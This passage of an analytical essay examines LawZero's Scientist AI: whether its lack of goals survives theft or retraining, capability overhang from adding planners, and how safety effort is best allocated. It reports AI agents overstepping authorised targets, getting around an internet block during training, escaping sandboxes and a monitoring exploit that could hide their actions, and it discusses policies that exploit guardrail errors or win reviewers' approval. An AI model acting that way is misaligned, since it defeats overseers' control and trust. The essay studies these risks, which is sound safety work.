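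Training can also put restraint into the weights. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test itself, and a model that passes it may still overstep in other situations. But restraint that comes from training stays with the weights wherever they are run, at least until someone trains them again.

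### How long built-in restrictions last

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can continue its training. Research on language models has found that this often quickly removes restrictions added late in development. In 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that a small amount of further training undid the effects of leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

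Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models given safeguards after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But they tested only a limited amount of retraining, so someone with more data and computing power might still succeed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

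A model that has learned to refuse usually still has the knowledge it refuses to share, so further training only has to stop the refusals. If the model never encountered the material, further training has to teach it, which takes suitable text as well as computing time.

LawZero's method resembles filtering because it shapes the model from the start, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model would lose his mathematical guarantees. But there are several reasons to doubt that a Predictor's lack of goals would be as durable as the filtered models' lack of biology knowledge.

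### A missing skill and a missing goal

Supplying a skill usually takes much more information than supplying a goal. Teaching a model to operate a spillway takes manuals, records and the computing power to train on them, but someone can give a planner a goal by writing "keep the reservoir above 50 units". A Predictor that can interpret ordinary language can already identify which outcomes would satisfy that sentence, and the better it interprets language, the less a person has to explain.

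The Predictor's weights would also contain much of the knowledge needed to pursue goals, and would lack only a preference for one outcome over another. When Wiblin asked whether Scientist AI might be incompetent at practical tasks, such as using a web page, Bengio said that developers could train it on records of any agent's actions and what followed.

It is much easier to give the Predictor a goal than to give a model trained on filtered data the dangerous information it lacks. Someone who wants to get around the filtering through the prompt has to find that information first, whereas anyone who wants to give the Predictor a goal already has one and can write it into a planner's queries without changing the weights.

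Retraining would still appeal to someone who wanted an agent that was faster or more fluent with tools. Nobody has measured how much retraining that would take, but Bengio's research plan suggests that training can move a model a long way between prediction and agency. He proposes taking a leading model, which today would be an agent, and continuing its training with Scientist AI's data and objective. He hopes the model will become more honest as training goes on and keep its capabilities. If that works, training by reward could probably move a Predictor toward agency.

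Retraining a world model into an agent might be slow for some goals. Reward training needs tasks that a model can attempt many times and a way to score each attempt. Trainers can easily supply these for booking flights or fixing software, but would struggle to do so for increasing a company's profits over ten years, because each attempt would take a decade without a very good simulation. Retraining would therefore be more likely to produce an agent for short tasks, and the model's owner might have to use a planner for longer ones.

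LawZero's safety theorem would not protect against such retraining. Bengio and colleagues write that if training could reward consequences directly, it would not be surprising for dangerous Predictors to become much more common.

LawZero could also filter its training data, so that a stolen Predictor would contain less information about dangerous biology. But the Guardrail uses the same network as the rest of the system, and a Predictor trained without any text about toxins might fail to recognise a dangerous procedure and let the answer through. A developer could use an unfiltered model for the Guardrail and a filtered one for users' questions, but would have to train both. Filtering out knowledge of goals would be much harder, since it would mean removing most of what people have written about human motives.

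### Scientist AI's protections by layer

LawZero writes that its training should produce "neither sycophant nor schemer". The resulting Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without being motivated to follow it. It would therefore have no tendency to refuse, and only the scaffold could withhold a dangerous answer. Someone who stole the Predictor would only have to run it without the scaffold to get such answers, whereas they might have to train away the refusals of an ordinary chat model.

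The table below shows what would happen to each protection if someone tried to get around it. An outside user can only send queries to a service, while the operator runs that service and controls its code. Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't have the operator's code but can run the model without it. The entries assume that LawZero's training works as intended.

| Protection | Layer | Outside user | Operator | Someone with a copy of the weights |
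|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals from training | Weights | Survives | Survives until the operator retrains the model | Survives until they retrain the model |
| Estimates of what is true, without imitation | Weights and form of query | Survives if the service accepts only factual queries | Operator can allow imitation | They can ask for imitation |
| No memory between queries | Design of the Predictor | Users can paste in earlier answers | Operator can store a history | They can store a history |
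| Guardrail, with its definition of harm and risk threshold | Scaffold | Survives unless a query fools it | Operator can change or remove it | Lost |
| Audited rules for choosing outputs | Scaffold | Survives, but users can rank the answers themselves | Operator can change the rules | Lost |
| No connection to tools | Deployment | Users can connect the answers to their own tools | Operator can add tools | Lost |
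| Limits on queries, and logs of them | Deployment | Survives | Operator can switch them off | Lost |

The lack of goals is the only protection that a copy of the weights would reliably keep without its holder's cooperation. It would mainly benefit the holder, because the Predictor would not work against them for reasons of its own. Other people would gain some safety too, since an honest forecast might stop a careless holder from causing an accident, but they would gain none if the holder meant to do harm.

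Bengio acknowledged this in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that a person who wanted AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail or even tell the AI 'fend for yourself.'" He considered this as dangerous as an unintended loss of control, and concluded that technical safety is not enough without international agreements.

Neither act in Bengio's example requires retraining. Removing the guardrail means deleting a step in the scaffold. Telling the AI to fend for itself gives it a goal, but that would work only if the system already had a planner or some other agentic scaffold.

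The weights would still contain the knowledge of harm that the Guardrail relies on. A responsible person with a copy could restore the check with a few lines of code, but a malicious one could use the same knowledge to search for plans more likely to cause harm.

The safety theorem covers only a Predictor running behind a Guardrail, so removing the Guardrail also takes the system outside the theorem, even if the weights stay the same. Without the Guardrail, the same Predictor could still give accurate answers about how to make a toxin.

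Auditors can read a threshold in a program much more easily than they can find a preference in a network, which helps an honest operator. Bengio says society should decide how much risk the threshold allows. In practice, the threshold would be a number in the operator's code, so the public would depend on the operator to leave it in place and on auditors to check the version being run.

The agent that Bengio plans to build would put more of the protection into the weights, because its developers would train the policy itself to be cautious. Some of that caution might remain in a stolen copy after the thief deleted the scaffold. But the thief would also get a working policy without having to build one. If trained caution disappears as quickly as trained refusals do, putting both the policy and the caution into the weights could make a theft more dangerous.

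## Whether withholding planners stores up a sudden jump

The weights of a Predictor could improve every year while its owner kept planners away from it. If someone then attached a planner, several years' worth of new ability to act would appear at once. Capability overhang is the gap between what a deployed system does and what the same weights could do with a better planner or scaffold. Researchers can measure it on a fixed set of tasks:

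overhang = score with the best known planner or scaffold − score as deployed.

The overhang grows when the owner improves the weights, and also when anyone publishes a better planner, even if the weights stay the same. The ability that someone could add by retraining needs a separate measurement, because retraining changes the weights.

### Five years without a planner

Suppose a dam company has tasks that take 20 correct steps in a row, such as preparing a river system for a storm. It buys a better Predictor each year but attaches no planner. Its staff type questions by hand and finish only a few tasks before the deadline. The numbers in this table are invented.

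| Year | Chance that a planner gets one step right | Tasks completed with a planner | Tasks completed as deployed | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| 2 | 95% | 36% | 12% | 24 points |
| 3 | 98% | 67% | 14% | 53 points |
| 4 | 99% | 82% | 16% | 66 points |
| 5 | 99.5% | 90% | 18% | 72 points |

The third column is the second raised to the 20th power, so small improvements in the model add up to a large gap. If the company used a planner from the start, its success rate would never rise by more than 31 points in a year. If it waited until year five, the rate would go from 16% to 90% in one year.

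Both paths end at the same level. Waiting spares the valley four years of decisions by an unreliable planner, but it also means engineers never see the planner fail while it is weak, when its mistakes would be easier to notice and correct.

### Christiano's argument

In a 2023 forum post about publishing what language models can do, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general case against holding agents back. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, he argued, a small extra investment could later improve performance a great deal, and developers would make it quickly once the incentives grew.

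Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, since researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly. On these guesses, holding agents back neither helps nor hurts, because it gains one day now and loses half a day later that is worth just as much. He thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was a reasonable estimate of the later slowdown. For each day gained now, holding agents back would lose the equivalent of 1.8 days later if the slowdown is 0.9 days, but only 0.4 if it is 0.2.

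These figures are guesses about language-model agents, and Christiano was unsure whether anyone should deliberately speed up agent development. But the argument fits Scientist AI well, because its owner would spend heavily on training the Predictor and almost nothing, by design, on a planner.

Christiano also thought that agents built from steps people can read are safer than agents trained as a single unit. A commenter replied that developers would probably train agents end to end, which would make them hard to audit. A planner written in ordinary code around a Predictor is close to the kind of agent Christiano preferred. If withholding that planner led an impatient owner to train an agent by reward instead, the owner would end up with an opaque system rather than a readable one.

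### What a delay can buy

A delay gives people time to prepare defences, but they have to know to start. If utilities needed three years to replace vulnerable control software, the dam company's delay would let them finish before the planner arrived. But a utility that saw the deployed system complete 18% of its tasks would have little reason to expect 90%. Christiano believes governments respond largely to what AI systems can already do, which suggests that a hidden overhang would waste much of the time gained.

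The owner could publish the size of the overhang each year without releasing the planner. That would give a warning while keeping the ability out of use. It might also encourage competitors to build their own planners, but Christiano guessed that sharing information about capabilities does 5 to 10 times more good than the harm it does by speeding up progress.

During the delay, defenders could also ask the Predictor how likely a software patch is to leave a flaw open, or which dams face the greatest risk from a coordinated attack. Each year's improvement would directly give them better forecasts, while an attacker would need both access to the Predictor and a planner. But if the owner withheld planners from everyone, defenders would need another model to suggest where to look for unknown flaws.

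### If others build agents anyway

Under the definition above, competitors' work on planners and scaffolds would increase the Predictor's overhang, since its owner could borrow their methods. Some people answer Christiano's argument by saying that no overhang can form while other companies are selling agents, which is wrong under this definition.

The jump the rest of the world would experience is the converted Predictor's score minus the score of the best agent already in use. Suppose the converted Predictor completes 90% of the dam tasks in year five. If the best existing agent already completes 85%, the Predictor adds 5 points, even though its own score rises by 72. If that agent completes only 50%, the Predictor adds 40.

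AI methods have recently spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch's combined index of capabilities. So a converted Predictor would cause a large jump only if it were well ahead of its rivals, as Bengio thinks it might be, and nobody else had copied the method.

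### Enhancements measured in training compute

Research on language models gives some idea of how large an overhang can be. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed improvements that developers made to models after their main training, such as tools, prompts, agent scaffolds and ways of choosing among answers. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

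Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, a gain of 20 would equal a little over two years of growth. When an enhancement needed extra training, that training usually used less than 1% of the original run's compute.

Two of the cases resemble a planner added to a predictor. In one, a model wrote 100 solutions to a maths problem, and a second copy, trained to estimate whether a solution was correct, picked the best. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed one with 175 billion that answered directly, a gain of more than 26. The extra training took about 0.05% of the original compute, but each answer took 200 times as much compute to produce. In the other case, a tree search let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. The gain was above 10, but running the model took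 about 80 times as much compute.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, and researchers tend to publish comparisons that favour their own methods. A gain can also be high because extra training compute does little for that task, rather than because the enhancement is good. Multiplying the gains of several enhancements together is also unreliable, because each probably adds less once the others are in place.

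### Measurements from 2026

More recent comparisons keep the model fixed and change the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports tests of two models with three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of the differences could have been chance. However, the amount of text processed per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40.

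*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) compiles 64 cases in which the same model was run with two different harnesses. The median gap between the two scores was about 16 points, and the largest was 48. One person collected these results, so the median may depend on which comparisons he found.

The two findings are compatible. Three harnesses built for the same purpose probably share the features that matter most, so switching between them changes little. GPT-6 Astra's much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from replacing a minimal harness with one designed for the model. Overhang is more like the ARC-AGI-3 case, because a company that withholds planners deploys its model with almost no scaffold for action.

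### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

Developers usually turn a text predictor into an agent through reinforcement learning, and since 2025 researchers have disputed what this training contributes. Tests on the original model could reveal most of a coming jump if the training mainly draws out ability the model already has, but they could miss much of the jump if the training adds new ability.

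The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the original model's answers to the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses did not explain the result.

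Yue and colleagues also compared each trained model's success rate on one attempt with the original model's success rate within 256 attempts. The original was ahead by more than 40 points under all six training methods. So even the trained models fell far short of what the original weights could produce, given some way to recognise a correct answer. The comparison used an answer key, which is a perfect check, but a real planner would have to use an imperfect one.

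Other results support this view. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in maths from rewarding a model on a single problem, and one problem is unlikely to have taught it much. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods mostly strengthen ways of reasoning that were already dominant early in training.

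Critics answer that training can assemble solutions the original model would practically never produce. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training does this by improving steps the model can already carry out. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would succeed on about 0.1% of attempts, and would probably fail in all of 64 attempts. If training raised each step to 90%, the model would succeed on about 35% of attempts. Researchers could call this drawing out an old ability or creating a new one, but a test before training that looked only for complete solutions would have missed it.

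The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model taken directly from pretraining made it more likely to solve a problem, both in one attempt and within 32. When the model first learned to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more consistent.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) is the best attempt to reconcile the two sides. It describes experiments on small models in which the researchers controlled everything the models learned. The models first trained on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reward training never increased the share of those problems that they could solve within 128 attempts. But reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models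 could occasionally solve, improved their performance on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. For problems set in an unfamiliar context, the models needed some earlier exposure to that context. Reward training failed when the context made up 0.1% of the original data and worked well at 1%.

There is less evidence for agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed a second search that depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original never solved and failed on one that the original had solved. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, so the net gain of four on the search questions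 is only slightly larger than the ordinary variation. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of ability, but the result needs repeating with larger models.

In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as unsettled.

### What applies to a predictor

Every language model in these studies could already write answers for researchers to sample, score and reward. The Predictor has no pass@k score until something else proposes answers or a scaffold uses it to generate text.

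The maths experiment with 100 candidate solutions applies best to the Predictor, because its second model judged answers, as the Predictor would. The gains from teaching models to use tools apply poorly, since they came from training a policy. The results on reward training fall in between. LawZero wants the Predictor to learn from many records of people and other agents pursuing goals, so it would probably get more than the minimum exposure that Zhang and colleagues found necessary. But it would learn to judge those records, and nobody has tested whether reward could turn that knowledge into action as easily as it does in a model that writes.

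The compute-equivalent gain is also a poor measure for a pure predictor. Davidson and colleagues point out that it loses its meaning when no amount of extra training would let the model do the task on its own. This is true of V-JEPA 2, which could not move a robot arm without a planner, however much video it had learned from. For a predictor, the overhang is better reported as a difference in success rates.

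### A test before release

A Predictor's developer could measure its overhang by first having people attempt long tasks in a sandbox, using the service as customers would receive it. A red team imitating an attacker would then attempt the same tasks with the full weights, no Guardrail and the best planners available. The developer should repeat the test with 20, 10,000 and a million queries per task, because fewer attackers could exploit a gap that appears only at a million queries.

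The red team would also need to test the system that proposes the plans without the Predictor. In an invented example, customers complete 18% of the tasks, an ordinary language-model agent completes 55%, and the same agent completes 80% when the Predictor ranks its plans. The overhang is 62 points, but the Predictor adds only 25 points to what an attacker could do without it. Regulators would need both figures.

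Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes tests of what people could make a model do from tests of whether some input in ordinary use could unlock dangerous behaviour. A red team with a planner tests the effect of adding agency to a Predictor. It cannot replace tests for implicit agency, because it could find a large overhang in a Predictor with no goals, or a small one in a Predictor that training had made subtly biased.

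Retraining is harder to anticipate. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* suggests using pass@k, which takes little compute to measure, to predict whether reward training will work, since models with higher scores before training generally had higher scores afterwards. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how this prediction can fail. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one. Each model could do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After the same reward training, two of the models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded on 47.6% of attempts.

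The reason for the difference was in Gemma's logs. Before reward training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. A model with that success rate would fail all 9,600 attempts on the test problems about 64% of the time, so zero was the most likely score even though the model had some ability for training to reward. A nonzero score can also mislead, because reward training doesn't always make occasional successes reliable. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports problems that a model sometimes solved, and was rewarded for solving, but never learned to solve reliably.

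Qu proposes a more sensitive check, which gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes the rest. A system that could manage a storm from step ten but not from step one would have most of the skills it needed. The developer should also retrain the model slightly itself. With reward training alone, another of Qu's models, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at a success rate of zero. When it was first given 100 worked examples of combined operations, reward training raised its success rate from 6.4% to 45.2%.

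Any such result is a lower bound, because someone may invent a better planner after the test. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included a similar margin in its example protocol, partly because thieves could improve a stolen model. A Predictor's developer would have to retest old weights whenever planners improved, for as long as copies existed.

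## Where safety effort should go

A developer that finds a large overhang in testing can change how it trains the world model, restrict the planner, or control who runs the system and what the system can access. Each measure prevents only some failures, so a developer with a limited budget has to decide which failures it most wants to prevent.

### Changing the world model

Honest training is meant to prevent implicit agency. If LawZero's assumptions hold, a Predictor trained to match the Bayesian posterior would rarely develop goals that distort its answers. It could still make errors that don't come from such goals, and it would answer a saboteur's questions as accurately as an engineer's.

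A developer can also limit what the model knows. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data protected language models better than safeguards added later. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggest that researchers work on leaving out knowledge of people, a much broader category.

Their main argument is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people audit the design before building it. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it has learned what people approve of, its design may be better at winning the auditors' approval than at serving passengers.

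Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 69% chance of being good. If the AI learns the reviewers' tastes and they approve 60% of its bad designs, that chance falls to 27%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a design, engineers adjust the AI and try again, so they may eventually keep a version whose flaws the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than pressure from the AI's own search, because it acts only once per round of debugging.

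Kumar and Garrabrant worry about programming errors. A bug that reverses the sign of an objective about solving puzzles makes the AI fail at puzzles, but the same bug in an objective about human welfare makes the AI work against people, with a model of what hurts them. An accurate model of people would also help an AI manipulate them or hide what it was doing. Kumar and Garrabrant think that modelling people makes an agent only slightly more likely to form inside the system.

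The argument about audits applies less to the Predictor, since LawZero's training never rewards an answer because someone approves of it, but it applies in full once someone adds a planner. If the goal is "the inspector approves this schedule", the planner will search for whatever persuades the inspector, using the Predictor's model of how inspectors respond. It couldn't do this with a Predictor that modeled only rivers and gates. Leaving out human models would therefore limit the damage from added agency, even in a stolen copy, until someone retrained it.

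Keeping knowledge of people out of a system has serious drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that it is hard even to specify a transit system without modelling the people who will ride it, and that puzzles contain clues about whoever wrote them. A system that knows nothing about people also can't work out what a vague request means. LawZero has chosen to include knowledge of people, because its Guardrail has to recognise harm to them, including psychological harm.

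Developers could still leave models of people out of specialised systems. A system that designs materials or controls a sluice gate from sensor readings may need little psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant say a model of people should be either very good or absent, so developers should decide early whether to include one.

### Restricting the planner

Hard limits like those LeCun proposes prevent a planner from choosing any plan that it predicts will break a written rule. They do not protect against harms that no rule covers or that the world model fails to predict.

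Another approach is to limit how hard the planner searches. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilization, in which the planner chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the plans that people might ordinarily propose. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is harmful but passes every check. Even if all the harmful plans are in the top 1%, they make up only one in 10,000 of the plans there. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan could choose a harmful one every time.

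The risk of quantilization choosing a harmful plan adds up over repeated decisions, so a controller making 100 decisions a day could choose one about once every 100 days in the worst case. Quantilization also gives up performance, because the best plan is usually better than a random one from the top 1%, so an operator in a competitive market would be tempted to raise the cutoff.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, describes a system meant to provide a stronger assurance than low risk. The system has a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right.

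A simple dam shows what such a proof can establish. The reservoir overflows above 80 units and starts the day at no more than 50. Under the world model, no more than 25 units flow in per day. Each evening the controller releases everything above 50, and the gate can release up to 30. The level therefore never exceeds 75 during the day and is back at 50 or below by night, so the same reasoning applies the next day. The reservoir will never overflow under any pattern of rain the model allows. Testing couldn't establish that, because engineers can't test every pattern.

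If 35 units flow into the reservoir in one day, the level reaches 85 and the reservoir overflows, even though the proof contains no mistake, because the world model was wrong about the river.

Finding proofs has become much easier since 2024. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with help from a research version of Anthropic's model Claude. The volunteer communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library say they have verified it. An AI that can help with such a proof could probably handle many proofs about controllers. But that would not make the world model's assumptions true, and someone would still have to write the specification.

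Bengio considers the specification the main obstacle. He told 80,000 Hours that proof-based methods need a mathematical formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and that nobody can write one for matters involving people and society. For example, "nobody suffers because of the dam" is hard to formalise, unlike "the level stays below 80".

Scientist AI instead uses descriptions of harm in ordinary language. Suppose a plan would flood a meadow where a farmer sometimes grazes sheep. If the Predictor gives a 30% probability that this falls within the stated harm, the Guardrail would block the plan if its limit were below 30%, without anyone having to define the harm exactly. This flexibility sacrifices certainty, so the two methods may work best together. Engineers could prove that the controller is safe if inflow stays below 25 units a day, then use the Predictor to estimate the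 probability of a larger inflow. If that estimate is 0.5% a year and is correct, the risk of overflow is at most 0.5% a year.

### Training the policy and the guardrail together

Bengio plans to train an agent's policy and guardrail as one network, because a policy trained separately could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Records of which proposals the guardrail rejected would help the policy do this. He told 80,000 Hours that a contest between real adversaries is "hopeless", because there will always be a way around any guardrail.

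Suppose a guardrail blocks any plan for operating a dam if it estimates more than a 2% chance of a flood. A familiar plan would save 80 units of water, and the guardrail estimates its flood risk at 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 1.5%. An unusual plan would save 95 units. Its estimated risk is also 1%, but the range is 0% to 30% because the guardrail has seen few similar plans. The true risk is 20%. A policy rewarded for saving water would learn to propose the unusual plan, since the guardrail's best estimate is below the limit.

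The scaffold could block that plan by comparing the limit with the top of the range. But the policy would still be good at finding gaps, and it might next find a plan about which the guardrail was confident but wrong. Joint training is meant to keep the policy from learning that skill, because developers would not optimise the choice of actions where the estimates of harm were unreliable. In the example, training would not push the policy toward the unusual plan, so it would have less chance to learn what such plans have in common.

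Bengio claims that the resulting agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any harmful goal that a randomly initialised network could not achieve by luck. He says this guarantee comes from training that penalises departures from the Bayesian posterior and does not depend on the ranges being accurate. The ranges add a margin of safety.

The published work does not yet support that claim for agents. Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work. In the interview, Bengio explained the aim of joint training but gave no algorithm for it.

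The definition of harm will also matter more for an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say the Predictor can work with an imperfect one, because the definition affects only the Guardrail and not the Predictor's training. An agent that compares thousands of plans puts this pressure on the definition, since the agent will favour a plan that does damage the definition misses. Considering several meanings of "harm" would help with ambiguous cases but not with a harm that none of them cover.

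An agent also needs something safe to do when the guardrail rejects its plan. A chat service can decline to answer, but a dam controller that does nothing during a storm may flood the town. Bengio and colleagues say designers will need a conservative default action or policy for such cases.

Joint training also makes an agent's plans and the checks on them less independent. Two unrelated checks that each miss 5% of dangerous plans will together miss 0.25%. If one network both proposes the plan and checks it, a single error could affect both, and the share missed could stay at 5%. Wiblin raised a similar problem with Anthropic's apparent decision to have its Mythos model monitor itself. He suggested that a less intelligent monitor might still be valuable if it were built differently, and Bengio agreed. A jointly trained agent would benefit from an outside monitor for the same reason.

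LawZero's first product would be a monitor of this kind, a guardrail for agents that other companies have trained. Bengio thinks a capable policy can find gaps in this arrangement. He told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail "isn't the full answer" but would reduce some risks and allow time to build the agent.

### Controlling deployment

Developers can protect a model's weights from theft, release the model in stages, restrict its tools, monitor what it does and let outsiders test it. Governments can require any of these measures. They work on any model, including one whose goals nobody understands, but only while the operator keeps them in place.

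After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

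On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the automatic stop that OpenAI had expected did not happen, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI added that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", so the penalty had not been enough to prevent it.

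OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

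OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, apparently counting from the incident itself. OpenAI announced the wider pause around 25 September, so the halt to all frontier training lasted about six days.

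During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

Outside evaluators had also found problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

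The pause stopped frontier models from using tools while known gaps were open, and OpenAI could impose it without understanding why the agent had behaved as it did. The pause didn't change the models' tendencies, which OpenAI dealt with separately by deciding not to resume training the model involved in the incident. OpenAI also set its own condition for ending the pause and judged for itself when it had met that condition. A less cautious or less wealthy company could have continued without pausing.

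Restricting public release would not have prevented the September incident, which happened during training. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, but employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased, more capable models might never reach the public. According to Exame, Anthropic replied that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk.

Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while continuing smaller experiments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the capabilities of its successors. He suggested that a law requiring such a wait start at 60 to 90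 days.

Amodei argues that only law can make all companies take such precautions. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as employees. These proposals would make safety depend much less on companies' own judgement, but they are not yet law. In September, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

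### How the best allocation depends on the threat

The table compares how well these measures protect against goals that arose in training, an operator who adds a planner, and someone who copies the weights. It assumes each measure works as intended.

| Measure | Goals that arose in training | Operator adds a planner | Someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | Main defence | No protection from a harmful goal | No protection from a harmful goal |
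| Leaving out people or dangerous subjects | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage until the thief retrains the model |
| Constraints and proofs in the planner | Fail if the predictions are biased | Help only if the operator uses them | Thief can leave them out |
| Joint training of policy and guardrail | Meant to prevent harm | Offers a safer ready-made agent | May last until the thief retrains the model |
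| Monitoring and limits on tools | Limit the damage | Operator can switch them off | Thief can leave them out |
| Security of weights | No protection | No protection | Main defence |
| Outside evaluation and law | May detect the problem | Main defence | Can require better security |

If the main danger is goals that arose in training, most of the effort should go into how developers train and examine the model, because one flawed training run affects every customer. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same Predictor, and each installs its own monitor with a 90% chance of catching a harmful bias. If the Predictor has such a bias, about 100 companies are still exposed, whereas better training could protect all of them. The rest of the effort should go to monitors built on different models, because a planner's constraints and a guardrail that rely on the same biased predictions could fail together.

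Further spending on honest training helps much less if an operator is likely to add a planner. It may even make the planner more attractive, since better predictions lead to better plans. A careless operator might accept a ready-made agent with a built-in guardrail, which is a good reason to develop Bengio's version. An operator with bad intentions would not accept it, so safety effort has to go into people and rules the operator does not control, such as assessors inside the company and laws that cover internal use.

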